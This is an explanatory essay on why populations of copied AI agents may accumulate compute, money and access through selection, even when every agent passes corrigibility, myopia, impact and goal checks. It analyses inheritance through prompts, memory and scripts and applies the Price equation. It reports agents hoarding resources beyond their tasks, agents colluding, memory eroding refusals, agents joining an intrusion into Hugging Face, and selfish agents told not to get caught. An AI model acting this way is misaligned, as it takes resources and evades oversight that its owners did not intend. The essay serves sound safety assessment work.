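# Why corrigible, myopic or low-impact AI systems may still accumulate resources as a population

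## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Most research on AI safety treats safety as something that a single system has or lacks. In *Interactive Alignment*, an economics paper on populations of AI agents, Chassang (2026) makes the same observation about research on alignment, which means that an AI system acts as the people responsible for it intend. Developers check whether a system accepts correction, how far ahead it plans, how much it disturbs its surroundings and what it is trying to get. But companies run many AI systems and copy the ones that do well. This copying could lead the whole population to accumulate computing power, money and access even if every system passes every check.

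A firm might buy its materials through several hundred AI procurement agents. Each agent stops when a manager tells it to, stays under a spending limit, and plans only for its current order, because its training scored it on single orders. An outside auditor has looked for hidden goals in the underlying model and found none. Every quarter, the firm ranks the agents by how much they earned and replaces the lowest earners with copies of the highest earners that have slightly reworded prompts.

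Now suppose that, because of an accident of wording in their instructions, a few agents reserve more computing time than an order needs and leave supplier accounts open after the order closes. The spare computing time brings quotes in sooner, and the open accounts happen to make the next order cheaper. These agents earn more, so managers copy them each quarter. After two years most of the firm's agents do the same, and its computing bill and number of open credit lines have grown as a result. No agent resisted a stop command, planned beyond its order or broke its limit, and no one at the firm decided that the agents should hold more resources.

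### Four safeguards, applied to one system at a time

A *per-system safeguard* is a property that developers require of one AI system at a time, or a test that they apply to one at a time. The procurement firm has some form of all four safeguards relevant to this question.

A *corrigible* system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people in charge of it. *Shutdownability*, the narrowest part of corrigibility, means that operators can switch the system off without it resisting. An agent could be shutdownable without being corrigible, for example if it halted on command but worked around every edit to its instructions. Corrigibility constrains how a system responds to intervention, but not what it does when nobody intervenes or how often anybody will.

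*Myopic training* limits a system's time horizon by rewarding it only for near-term results, so that it has no learned reason to invest in later ones. For example, a procurement agent scored on single orders gained nothing in training from making its later orders easier.

An *impact penalty* reduces a system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world or its own power. The system trains on R − λD, where R is the reward for the task, D is the size of the change and λ is the amount subtracted per unit of change. The *baseline* is the state of affairs against which D is measured. The penalty constrains the system's effects. The firm's spending limit does too, but more bluntly, by setting a fixed cap instead of subtracting from the reward. The difference can matter because a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty, as *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo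 and Zhao, 2026) points out.

A *goal audit* is an investigation of what one model is disposed to pursue. An audit changes nothing inside the model, so it constrains goals only if somebody holds back the models that fail. An auditor might look for an *acquisitive disposition*, a stable tendency to gain or keep resources beyond what the task needs. This definition concerns behaviour, so the agents that leave accounts open have such a disposition whether or not anything inside them represents open accounts as a goal.

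### Selection without wanting

A *variant* is a version of a system that differs from others in some inherited way. *Selection* is a change in how common variants are because people copy, fund or retain some more than others. A *lineage* is a set of systems linked by descent, through copied weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts, memory, tools or configuration.

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection: individuals must vary, successors must resemble their predecessors, and different variants must leave successors at different rates. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies these conditions to AI. It also gives a stricter version, after the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must help cause the unequal copying. The procurement firm meets both versions through its quarterly ranking.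 Copying doesn't have to be exact, since a model trained from scratch still inherits something from its predecessor if the firm reuses the old architecture and data.

None of these conditions involves a desire. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, drives an infected ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it and becomes the fluke's next host. Lo and Zhao (2026) say in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI behaviour that supports replication can likewise become more common without any intention to reproduce.

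One experiment comes fairly close to the procurement case. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of twenty agents answering arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged one unit for each token (a fragment of text) that an agent wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a copy of one of the five most profitable, with its prompt reworded. Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors and fell from 37% to 10% in the one that charged for tokens. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback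 and had no memory, so they could not strategise.

Accuracy also rose in a control condition with random removals, from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but rewording alone may have pushed prompts towards more careful work, which slightly complicates the first result. The collapse to 10% is cleaner evidence because it ran against any such drift. It is also more worrying, because that market paid the same 100 units for a wrong answer as for a right one, so agents gained nothing by being wrong. Terse agents did well because they were cheap, but they are bad at long multiplication. Similarly, a firm that pays only for fast delivery could end up with agents that hoard computing time, if agents that hoard also tend to be faster. The experiment did not test whether they do, because its agents had nothing to acquire. Its results therefore support the mechanism but do not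 show whether it would favour accumulating resources.

Scoring copies one by one can even favor a lineage that will die out. Brennan and colleagues imagine an environment that rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%. In each generation, the rewarded action is the same for every copy, and only the copies that took it reproduce. A copy that always does the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage made up only of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% obey the rule, although its average member succeeds only 68% of the time. The exact split depends on these all-or-nothing rules for reproduction.

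### How this differs from a machine that reasons its way to power

A more familiar argument, Nick Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence*, raises a similar worry based on how a single agent reasons. It holds that certain things, such as resources and continued operation, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would serve many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a core of the thesis for agents that maximise expected utility, but finds that it often predicts little unless one already knows the agent's goals or the agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. The selection argument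 does not require agents to reason about what is useful. An agent can leave supplier accounts open without having worked out that open accounts are useful, and even if it cannot reason about the future at all. So Thorstad's objection, even if it is right, does not weaken the selection argument, and a safeguard that only removes this kind of reasoning would not prevent selection.

### The selection argument

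1. People copy AI systems, or build new ones out of old ones, and the new systems inherit traits from their predecessors.
2. Systems differ in how much they acquire, and part of that difference is inherited.
3. Acquiring more leads to more copies or more funding.
4. Nobody offsets that advantage.
5. So the acquisitive share of the population rises.

The fifth premise follows almost arithmetically from the first four, and the mathematics of selection mainly adds how fast. Premise 1 holds under ordinary commercial practice. Premise 2 can hold even if every system is safe. For example, under a spending limit of $50,000, an agent that commits $20,000 and another that commits $49,000 are both compliant.

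Premise 3 is an empirical claim and could easily be false in a given firm. Hoarded computing time costs money, and if the firm charges it to the agents' accounts, agents that hoard less may do better. Some models assume the premise. Chassang's agents run farms, brew beer together and choose how much to send to humans and how much to put into expansion. Farms that die go to the agents that invested most in expansion, so an agent that sends more beer to humans tends to leave fewer successors. In simulations with language models, selfish variants soon displaced agents instructed only to share. That result follows naturally from the rules of the game, which real deployments need not have.

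*The Selfish Machine* denies premise 4, which is about people, by arguing against Hendrycks that humans breed AI systems as they breed dogs. In formal work, the answer depends on what buyers can observe. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model a competitive economy in which AI-run machines make both consumer goods and more machines. If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, machines that divert too much output into building more machines fall in price and die out. If buyers see only a noisy signal of performance, however precise, machines that divert slightly too much will spread, and the only stable outcome is one in which human consumption is zero. Small deviations are so hard to detect that the price penalty shrinks faster than the reproductive advantage does. The model is an idealised economy in which only price-taking firms and consumers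 respond to the problem, so the zero-consumption result should not be read as a forecast. But profit-seeking buyers in real economies may also fail to offset a reproductive advantage that they cannot observe exactly.

Lo and Zhao reach a result more favourable to humans from different assumptions. In their model, AI instances that share the same technology sometimes fail together, and humans decide which to restore. If humans mostly restore those that have helped them, selection can favour helping even though it slows a lineage's growth in normal times. The effect disappears when humans are poor judges of who helped, or when AI lineages can restore themselves.

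### Hendrycks's version, and where it goes further

Hendrycks's paper is the best-known statement of the selection argument. Its two premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because companies and militaries under competitive pressure will hand more and more decisions to whichever agents perform best. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. In one of his examples, a responsible company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to do better, and it spreads.

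He also argues that steering one AI agent is different from steering the whole system of agents. Hendrycks's lecture slides under the same title use Thomas Schelling's model of housing to show why. In the model, residents want only a little over a third of their neighbours to belong to their own group and move if they don't get it, yet they end up highly segregated.

Several of his conclusions go well beyond the five steps above. The law-breaking agent wins by dropping a constraint, whereas the procurement agents keep all of theirs. He expects selection to favour deception and self-preservation as well as acquisition. He describes "fitness maximizers", AIs that rewrite their own values until they care only about propagating, and he thinks humans could end up as a displaced, second-class species. He also counts human choice as natural selection, including when a company picks the more competitive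 AI, and on this view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. I think this is more than a matter of labels, because it makes premise 4 look settled when that premise depends on who is choosing and what they are choosing for.

The three conditions guarantee that something will spread, but what spreads depends on what users and companies reward. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, web browsers varied, inherited code and spread at unequal rates, and they became faster and more secure. He also concedes in an appendix that hoarding power can lower an agent's fitness, because an agent may do better by giving resources to its offspring. This matters less here than it seems to, since those resources stay within the lineage.

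### What accumulation counts

*Accumulation* means growth in the share of computing power, money, energy and access controlled through AI systems, whoever legally owns them. The accounts that the procurement firm's agents keep open count, even though the firm owns them. An increase in the number of copies counts only if the copies together control a larger share.

Step 5 therefore does not quite establish accumulation, because acquisitive variants could make up a growing share of a shrinking fleet and hold fewer resources in total. For accumulation to follow, the fleet has to stay roughly the same size, or its owner has to give it more resources as it earns more, as owners of profitable things tend to do. The worry is that accumulation can go a long way without anyone having chosen it, though it is not bad by definition and the firm might welcome it.

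The question also assumes that the safeguards work as intended on each system. In practice they often don't. Brennan and colleagues recount an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents, each placed in its own isolated environment, turned a shared software registry into a message board. About 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform widely used for sharing AI models. Better per-system safeguards might have prevented that. In the harder case, every agent stops when told, responds only to near-term reward, receives its full impact penalty and has passed a competent audit. Even then, a safeguard can block the selection argument only by making one of premises 1 to 4 false. It would have to interrupt inheritance, even out how much systems acquire, cut the link between acquiring and multiplying, or give somebody both the means and a reason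 to offset the advantage.

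## Identifying what is copied and where acquisitive dispositions are stored

The auditor correctly found no hidden goals in the procurement firm's model. The agents' habit of leaving supplier accounts open came from the wording of their prompts, which the firm copied every quarter and which an audit of the model alone would not cover. So before judging any safeguard, an assessor should list everything a successor receives from its predecessor.

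Much of that list will lie outside the model's weights. Engineers call the software around a model its *harness*. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) divides the harness into memory, which an agent reads and writes across sessions; skills, such as tools and sub-agents, which it runs; and protocols, such as system prompts and rule files. Developers can change all three without changing the weights. A successor may also receive things that aren't software, such as a budget or a credit line.

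### Three questions about each item

For each item on the list, the assessor asks who can change it, how long it lasts and whether it affects how much the system acquires.

The agents themselves can often change what is copied. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes customer-service agents with frozen weights that can save lessons to a shared memory so that "future agents" handle similar requests better. Any agent with this tool can therefore alter what later agents receive. In other systems, one program proposes a change and another decides whether to accept it, so the acceptance test matters more than the proposer. The evaluator in *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) accepts a new harness if it is valid, improves current results and keeps what already worked, so it could accept one that also made the agent hold more resources.

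How long an item lasts depends partly on design. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a local entry in the harness belongs to one session, while a global entry stays available to later ones. Operators can undo an edit using the system's version history, but this may not be enough if agents have since worked the same idea into a summary, a script or a rule. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on how to repair these later copies, or on whether a problem returns once the agent starts adapting again. A habit can also move into the weights, because developers train later models on records of what agents did.

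It is hard to judge whether an item affects acquisition just by reading it. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from the item's authority to influence a decision. A supplier's brochure in a database can be harmless until an agent retrieves it and treats its advice as an instruction. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) raises a similar problem for skills. Earlier safety tests scored a prompt or skill file in place, but a saved skill may be unsafe on a later task. For example, a script that opens a credit line in advance could be sensible for a large order but acquisitive for a small one.

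### Eight places to look

Acquisitive dispositions can be stored in a model's weights. For example, a model might request a larger machine than its task needs because the engineers in its training data did so. This disposition can spread even if nobody changes any weights. If a firm runs two frozen models and the one with the disposition earns more, the disposition spreads as the firm keeps moving work to that model.

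An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train and attach to a fixed model. If a firm trains one on transcripts of its most profitable agents, the adapter may learn their habit of reserving spare computing time, while the audited base model stays unchanged. A fine-tune, a retrained copy of the model, can learn the same habit without changing the original.

**System prompts.** "Never run short of capacity" reads like ordinary advice. An agent could follow it by reserving capacity that it will not use.

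**Memory and notes.** An agent might record that one supplier answered faster when the account had money in it. Later agents that retrieve this note could start keeping balances with every supplier.

A script for requesting quotes, stored in a tool or skill library, might open a new account each time it runs and contain no step for closing it. Agents that run the script will accumulate accounts even if nothing in their prompts or weights inclines them to keep accounts open.

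A successor that takes over its predecessor's logins also gets the credit lines, balances and reserved machines attached to them. If the reservations renew automatically, the successor keeps the machines without taking any action.

The code that schedules copies can hold an acquisitive disposition. For example, a scheduler might start another copy whenever more than ten orders are waiting and never stop one when the queue empties.

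An acquisitive disposition can be stored in the owner's rule for reinvesting earnings. For example, a firm might set each team's computing budget in proportion to last quarter's profit. This rule would give more computing power to the agents that earn more, even if it were kept in a spreadsheet that no AI system ever reads.

Prompts, notes and scripts can make one agent acquire more than another, as premise 2 of the selection argument requires. The scheduler and the reinvestment rule can then turn that difference into more copies or more funding, which is premise 3. An inventory of only the agents' own software would miss most of the evidence on premise 3.

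### Inheritance through code

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a program that breeds coding agents, is a clear case of inheritance outside the weights. It started with one agent, which had a frozen language model and two tools, for running commands and editing files. In each round, the program picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent studied the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code to produce a child. The child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. The program favored parents with high scores and few existing children, but it could pick any agent in the archive.

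The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On the full version of a second coding test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the code around it.

The improvement also carried over to a different model. The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A firm that replaces its model but keeps the harness continues the same lineage, so an acquisitive habit stored in that code could presumably persist too.

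Zhang and colleagues selected for test scores and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. But their rule for choosing parents did not include cost, and the evolved agents made several attempts at a task and had another model choose the best. This probably used more computing power per task. If the extra attempts helped solve the tasks, this is hardly an acquisitive disposition, but inspecting the frozen model would not have revealed the change in resource use.

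The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and the archive recorded each agent's ancestry. Other systems give agents more control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can modify the procedure for making modifications. An assessor of such a system would also have to list that procedure as an inherited item.

### Inheritance through prompts, skills and memory

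Agents can also rewrite their harness in the middle of a task. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on the video games Pokémon Red and Emerald. At regular intervals, a second call to the same model reviews the recent play for failures, such as walking in circles, and edits the agent's prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory without restarting the game. On Emerald with Gemini 3 Pro, agents that started with an almost bare harness and edited it reached every milestone at a median cost of $130, while agents that kept the bare harness reached 98% of milestones for $215. With the much weaker Flash-Lite model, the self-editing agents did worse than the bare ones, so how much a harness matters depends on the model that uses it.

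The researchers then started new runs with the skills, sub-agents and memory from a successful earlier run, and counted how often the new agents used what they had inherited. On Emerald, inherited entries accounted for at least 98% of use in every category. On Red, in the runs where editing continued, they accounted for 96.5% of skill use and 100% of memory use but only 6.4% of sub-agent use, because the agents rarely called sub-agents and mostly called ones they had just written. The benefit of inheritance on Red is unclear, because the paper's main text puts these runs ahead of runs from scratch at every milestone, while an appendix reports that they fell behind even the bare harness. The counts still show that successors can keep one part of what they inherit and drop another.

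Most of the entries agents wrote went unused, so an inventory should record how often agents use each item as well as whether it exists. But agents can rely heavily on saved skills. In a later post, also called *Continual Harness*, Karten reports that 62% of the agent's actions across 25 games came from them. The library's contents also depend on how agents are scored. In the Pokémon runs, the library leaned heavily towards route-finding programs, because using fewer button presses was the quickest way to reach milestones. A firm that scores its agents on how fast they get quotes might end up with a library of scripts that reserve capacity.

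Stored text can also help keep a bad habit going. In an earlier Pokémon project that Karten and colleagues describe, an agent wrote a menu tool and then left itself a note to trust the tool's output. It called the tool in the wrong format and repeated the same useless command 842 times. The agent was also trying to fly somewhere the game does not let players fly, so the note was not the only cause.

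### Agents that change with experience

Several studies have examined whether this kind of learning undoes safety training. The usual route, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), is for agents to save the episodes that earned good feedback and later retrieve the ones that resemble the current task. Whatever the agents did in those episodes then guides their new decisions, including behavior that nobody meant to reward.

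In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on software repairs for three rounds and distil strategies from its own attempts. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when these strategies were added to its prompt, although its weights were unchanged. Reminding the agent that the strategies were "for reference only" raised the rate only to 66.9%.

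They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved safely until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed. Because one episode in memory was enough to cause this change, an assessor who inspects such a system once a year could easily miss it.

These experiments measured refusals and bad advice, not acquisition. They show that memory can override a trained disposition, but the direction of the change depends on what earns a reward. In one experiment, experience made agents spend less and solve fewer hard problems. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, had agents solve maths problems either with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7 units, or by reasoning alone, at a cost of 0.2. The agents' prompts included their past choices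 and rewards, while their weights stayed fixed. After five rounds of easy problems, a model trained to use the tool used it on 17% of hard problems, down from 57%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%.

A second experiment by Han and colleagues tests behavior closer to acquisition. Eight agents each started with one unit of capital and chose whether to collude. In a typical game, collusion multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2 if enough agents joined in and by 0.8 if too few did. All eight agents could see the full history of choices and results. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion rose over three rounds, even among agents trained against it. When six or eight were needed, collusion fell, often to almost nothing. The paper's general conclusion that alignment erodes rapidly fits the games that needed few colluders better than those that needed many. In a separate bargaining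 game, a model trained to keep to its assigned role mostly kept to it throughout.

Where collusion spread, the evidence in favour of it was in a history that every agent read, so replacing one agent with a fresh copy would not have removed that evidence.

An assessor can locate a disposition by changing one thing at a time. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that update themselves with paired agents that don't. If the agent with the evolved harness hoards and the paired agent doesn't, the cause lies in the harness, and the assessor can restore the original prompt, memory and scripts one by one to find it. Running the evolved harness on a different model, as Zhang and colleagues did, tests whether the disposition would survive a model upgrade. An evolving harness need not become less safe, since *SafeEvolve* (2026) uses the same kind of process to evolve safety prompts and skills.

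### Rana and Singh's assessment

A letter in the journal *PNAS* proposes turning these concerns into a standard check. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want AI risk management to include an "evolvability risk assessment", which asks whether a model and the system around it together form a working evolutionary loop. They cite *Continual Harness* as a reason for urgency. The assessment would check at least five properties:

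- autonomous replication, or the creation of new instances;
- prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies that persist and pass to successors;
- sources of variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging models or making new tools;
- selection pressures, which may come from rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance, survival or evasion;
- access to the outside world through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an institution's own procedures.

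At the procurement firm, managers copy the agents, which never copy themselves. An assessor who looked only for autonomous replication would clear the firm, although it meets all of Lewontin's conditions for selection. The first property, "creation of new instances", should therefore include copying by anyone.

The five properties also indicate whether a system can evolve, but not in which direction. Agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market evolved towards short answers, yet that market has most of the same properties as one in which agents evolve towards hoarding. The inventory therefore needs a separate question about acquisition.

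Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, reward models (which score outputs during training) and deployment configurations. An assessor who finds a hoarding script could use these records to work out when it first appeared and which agents inherited it. The list omits spending authority and the reinvestment rule. Both should be added, because a deployment configuration might include an agent's budget but is unlikely to include the owner's reasons for raising it. The letter contains no data, and its thresholds for release are mostly prohibitions and required controls, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing on their own, with no numerical cut-offs.

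### A filled-in inventory

Suppose that the procurement firm now ranks its agents every week instead of every quarter and has given them a shared memory and a script library. All the agents run on one frozen model from an outside developer. An assessor might fill in the inventory like this:

| What a successor receives | Who can change it | How long it lasts | Effect on acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
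| Model weights | The outside developer | Until the firm switches model | The audit found none |
| Adapter | The firm's engineers | One quarter, but each version learns from transcripts of the last | Unknown, because nobody has tested it |
| System prompt | Managers, using a program that rewords the top earners' prompts | One week, then copied with changes | Some versions lead agents to reserve spare computing time |
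| Shared memory | Any agent | No expiry date | Forty notes recommend keeping balances with suppliers |
| Script library | Any agent, after a security review | Until somebody deletes the script | The quote script opens accounts and never closes them |
| Accounts and spending limit | The finance department | Accounts pass to successors; the limit changes weekly | Agents that spend their full limit get a higher one |
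| Scheduling code | Two engineers | Until they rewrite it | It adds copies when orders queue up and never removes them |
| Reinvestment rule | The finance director | One year | A fixed share of savings goes into the agents' computing budget |

The entries matter most in combination. The quote script opens accounts, the notes encourage agents to put money in them, and the balances use up the spending limit, which then rises. No single row looks alarming, and because agents write the notes, security reviewers approve the scripts and the finance department sets the limit, nobody at the firm oversees all three. The spending limit would be a good place to start, because it rewards agents for using money whether or not the orders need it. The assessor can also use the "unknown" against the adapter to decide which paired comparison to run next.

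### Choosing the unit

The assessor also has to decide whether to total resources by copy, lineage, product or firm. Each choice can obscure some of the accumulation.

Examining a single copy is the right way to check a spending limit, but it does not show that there are twice as many copies as last year, or that a new copy started with its predecessor's accounts.

The lineage is the natural unit for inherited habits, and some engineers already select at this level. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by scoring a whole clade (an ancestor and all its descendants). But lineages become less distinct when agents share things. At the procurement firm, a note by one agent can reach agents with different ancestors. Habits can also arrive from outside the firm. When Shao and colleagues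 offered agents software projects with hidden malicious code, the most cautious model refused only 7% of them, so an agent that takes tools from public libraries may also import code or habits it does not recognise.

If an acquisitive disposition is stored in a shared memory, a script library or a scheduler, the product is a better unit, which here means all the procurement agents together. The firm is the right unit if the disposition is stored in the reinvestment rule, but the firm's total can hide selection within it. If procurement agents gain computing power that the firm's other AI systems lose, the total stays flat while the more acquisitive agents control a larger share. If they gain it from departments that use no AI, this counts as accumulation because the share controlled through AI systems rises.

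For each item, the assessor can choose the smallest unit that contains every copy sharing it. The assessor should also track the firm's total resources, since that is where accumulation would show up.

Treating the model as the unit of selection, because it has a name, a version number and an audit report, hides variation among the agents. The procurement firm's safety team could truthfully report that the model has not changed for a year, even though the firm changes prompts and budgets every week and the agents add to a memory that never expires. If only the model counted, every agent would be identical and selection would look impossible. By the same standard, the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested would have counted as stable while its refusals fell by almost half.

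An incomplete description of a system usually shows up in the firm's accounts. If the computing bill and the number of open credit lines keep rising while the official description stays the same, the description may be missing something. But the firm may just be placing more orders, so the assessor should compare resources held per order before and after the increase. If that figure is rising too, the assessor should look for what changed outside the model.

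## Calculating whether selection favours accumulation

Resources held per order can rise because managers make more copies of the agents that hold more, or because the copies hold more than the agents they came from. Limits on copying would address the first cause but do little about the second, so an assessor needs to know how much each contributes. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for use in evolutionary biology, separates the two contributions.

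### The Price equation

Suppose that four procurement agents reserve different numbers of machines beyond what their orders need, and that the firm copies them unequally:

| Agent | Spare machines | Copies next quarter | Spare machines held by each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The average rises from 2 spare machines to 2.5. The Price equation for this change is

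Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait, the number of spare machines, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. An agent's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number of copies per agent, which is 1 here. Δz is the difference in z between an agent's copies and the agent itself, and E is the average over the original agents.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures the association between the trait and copying success. The assessor calculates it by multiplying each agent's w by its z, averaging the products and subtracting the average w times the average z. The products are 0, 2, 2 and 8, which average 3, so the covariance is 3 − (1 × 2) = 1. Unequal copying alone would therefore have added one machine to the average.

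The other term, E(w × Δz), is the change during inheritance. Agent 4's copies each reserve one machine fewer than it did, perhaps because the rewording weakened an instruction. Agent 4 left two copies, so it contributes 2 × −1 = −2, or −0.5 after averaging over the four agents. Agent 1 contributes nothing because it left no copies. As *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains, a parent that reproduces little has little effect on this term.

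The covariance also equals the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. In the example, each spare machine goes with half an extra copy and the variance is 2, so the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If all the agents reserved the same number of machines, the variance would be zero and premise 2 of the selection argument would fail. If reserving more brought no extra copies, the slope would be zero and premise 3 would fail. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, notes that the product equals the covariance even when the line fits badly.

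He also stresses that the equation is an identity and does not predict anything. It describes a change between two populations the assessor has already observed. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) adds that the equation's most abstract form contains too little information to follow several rounds of selection, so any projection needs an assumption about whether the association will last.

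The equation uses averages, so an assessor has to track the size of the population separately. The four original agents held 8 spare machines in total, an average of 2, and their four successors hold 10, an average of 2.5. If the firm had kept only three successors with that average, they would have held 7.5 machines, so the total would have fallen while the average rose.

### How long a takeover takes

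Suppose a firm runs two variants. Variant A's resources grow 5% per cycle, and those of variant B, which reinvests more, grow 10%. If each starts with 100 units, A has 105 after one cycle and B has 110, so B's share rises from 50% to 51.2%. The whole increase comes from the covariance, because every copy behaves exactly like its parent.

Each cycle multiplies the ratio of B to A by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the ratio after t cycles is the starting ratio multiplied by (1.10/1.05)^t. If B starts with 1% of the resources, the ratio is 1 to 99 and has to grow 99-fold for B to reach half:

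t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) = 4.595 / 0.0465 ≈ 99 cycles

A hundred rounds of copying take 25 years if the firm copies its agents every quarter, but under two years if it copies them every week, and no copy changes its behaviour during that time.

The early part of the takeover is easy to miss. After one cycle B has 1.05% of the resources, and after forty it still has only about 6%. A firm with quarterly cycles would have been watching for ten years by then, and B's advantage would have been the same throughout. The time to reach half depends heavily on the advantage and on how often the firm copies:

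| B's growth factor divided by A's | Cycles from 1% to half | Quarterly cycles | Weekly cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 462 | 115 years | 9 years |
| 1.048 | 99 | 25 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.10 | 48 | 12 years | 11 months |
| 1.20 | 25 | 6 years | 6 months |

If A grew by 5% per cycle and B by 10%, the fleet would expand about 250-fold in 99 cycles, which few firms would pay for. But the speed at which B's share rises depends only on the ratio of the two growth factors. If A shrank by 10% per cycle and B by 5.7%, B would take over just as quickly while the fleet shrank to almost nothing.

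### Why the reinvestment rate matters

Selection can favour B even if B is no better at its job than A. Suppose both variants earn 20% per cycle on the resources they hold, and A reinvests a quarter of this while B reinvests half. A then grows by 5% and pays its owner 15%, while B grows by 10% and pays 10%. If they start equal, B's payment overtakes A's after nine cycles because B has become so much larger. An owner looking only at the current cycle's payments would prefer A, but a patient owner might reasonably choose B.

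In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a related result about investors, which they restated in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). Each investor follows a savings rule, which sets the fraction of wealth to invest, and a portfolio rule, which divides the investment among securities. Each security pays out in one possible future state of the world. An investor who saves at the highest rate in the market and bets in line with the true probabilities has the highest expected growth in wealth share. If only one investor has rules this good, that investor eventually owns everything, whatever their reasons for following them.

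High savings can also make up for bad judgment. In a later version of the theory, an investor's long-run fate depends on a survival index, log β − I, where β measures patience and I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. For investors with logarithmic utility, β is the fraction of wealth they save. If two investors bet on a fair coin, one who saves 98% but thinks heads has a 60% chance scores −0.041, while one who saves 95% and knows the coin is fair scores −0.051. The mistaken investor has the higher score and so ends up with all the wealth in the long run.

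These results need strong assumptions. The survival index applies when there is a security for every possible state and total wealth stays within fixed limits. In economies that grow too fast, survival also depends on the shape of investors' utility functions. If some securities are missing, over-optimists can bid up prices until well-informed investors choose to save less and then disappear. More importantly for AI, investors in the model set their own savings rates and nobody outside the market can remove them. A finance director can set a procurement agent's savings rate and remove the agent. If the firm gave every agent the same budget whatever it earned, B could not reinvest more than A. So the theorem supports premise 3 where budgets follow earnings, but it assumes premise 4.

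Reserves can also help a firm survive bad luck. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes work by Dutta and Radner on firms whose owners choose how much profit to withdraw. Owners who maximise the expected value of their dividends leave only a limited amount in the firm, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Other policies give a firm some chance of surviving indefinitely. An agent with large supplier balances might similarly survive a bad quarter that eliminates an agent with smaller ones.

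None of this requires anyone to aim at growth. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that markets select firms by the profits they actually make, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. He imagined wages rising and every businessman saying, when asked, that he had not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour would still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm would come to use less labour. Similarly, every procurement agent could truthfully tell an assessor that it had not started hoarding, even while hoarding spread.

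### The data an assessor needs

To apply the Price equation, an assessor needs an earlier population, a later population, the trait value of each member and a map from each descendant to its ancestor, as *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) sets out. For AI systems, this means four kinds of record:

- the copies running at the start and end of each cycle;
- the budget, computing power, balances and access that each copy holds, and how much of this its work needs;
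- which copies the firm kept or withdrew, with dates and reasons;
- which earlier system each copy came from, including the source of its prompt, memory and tools.

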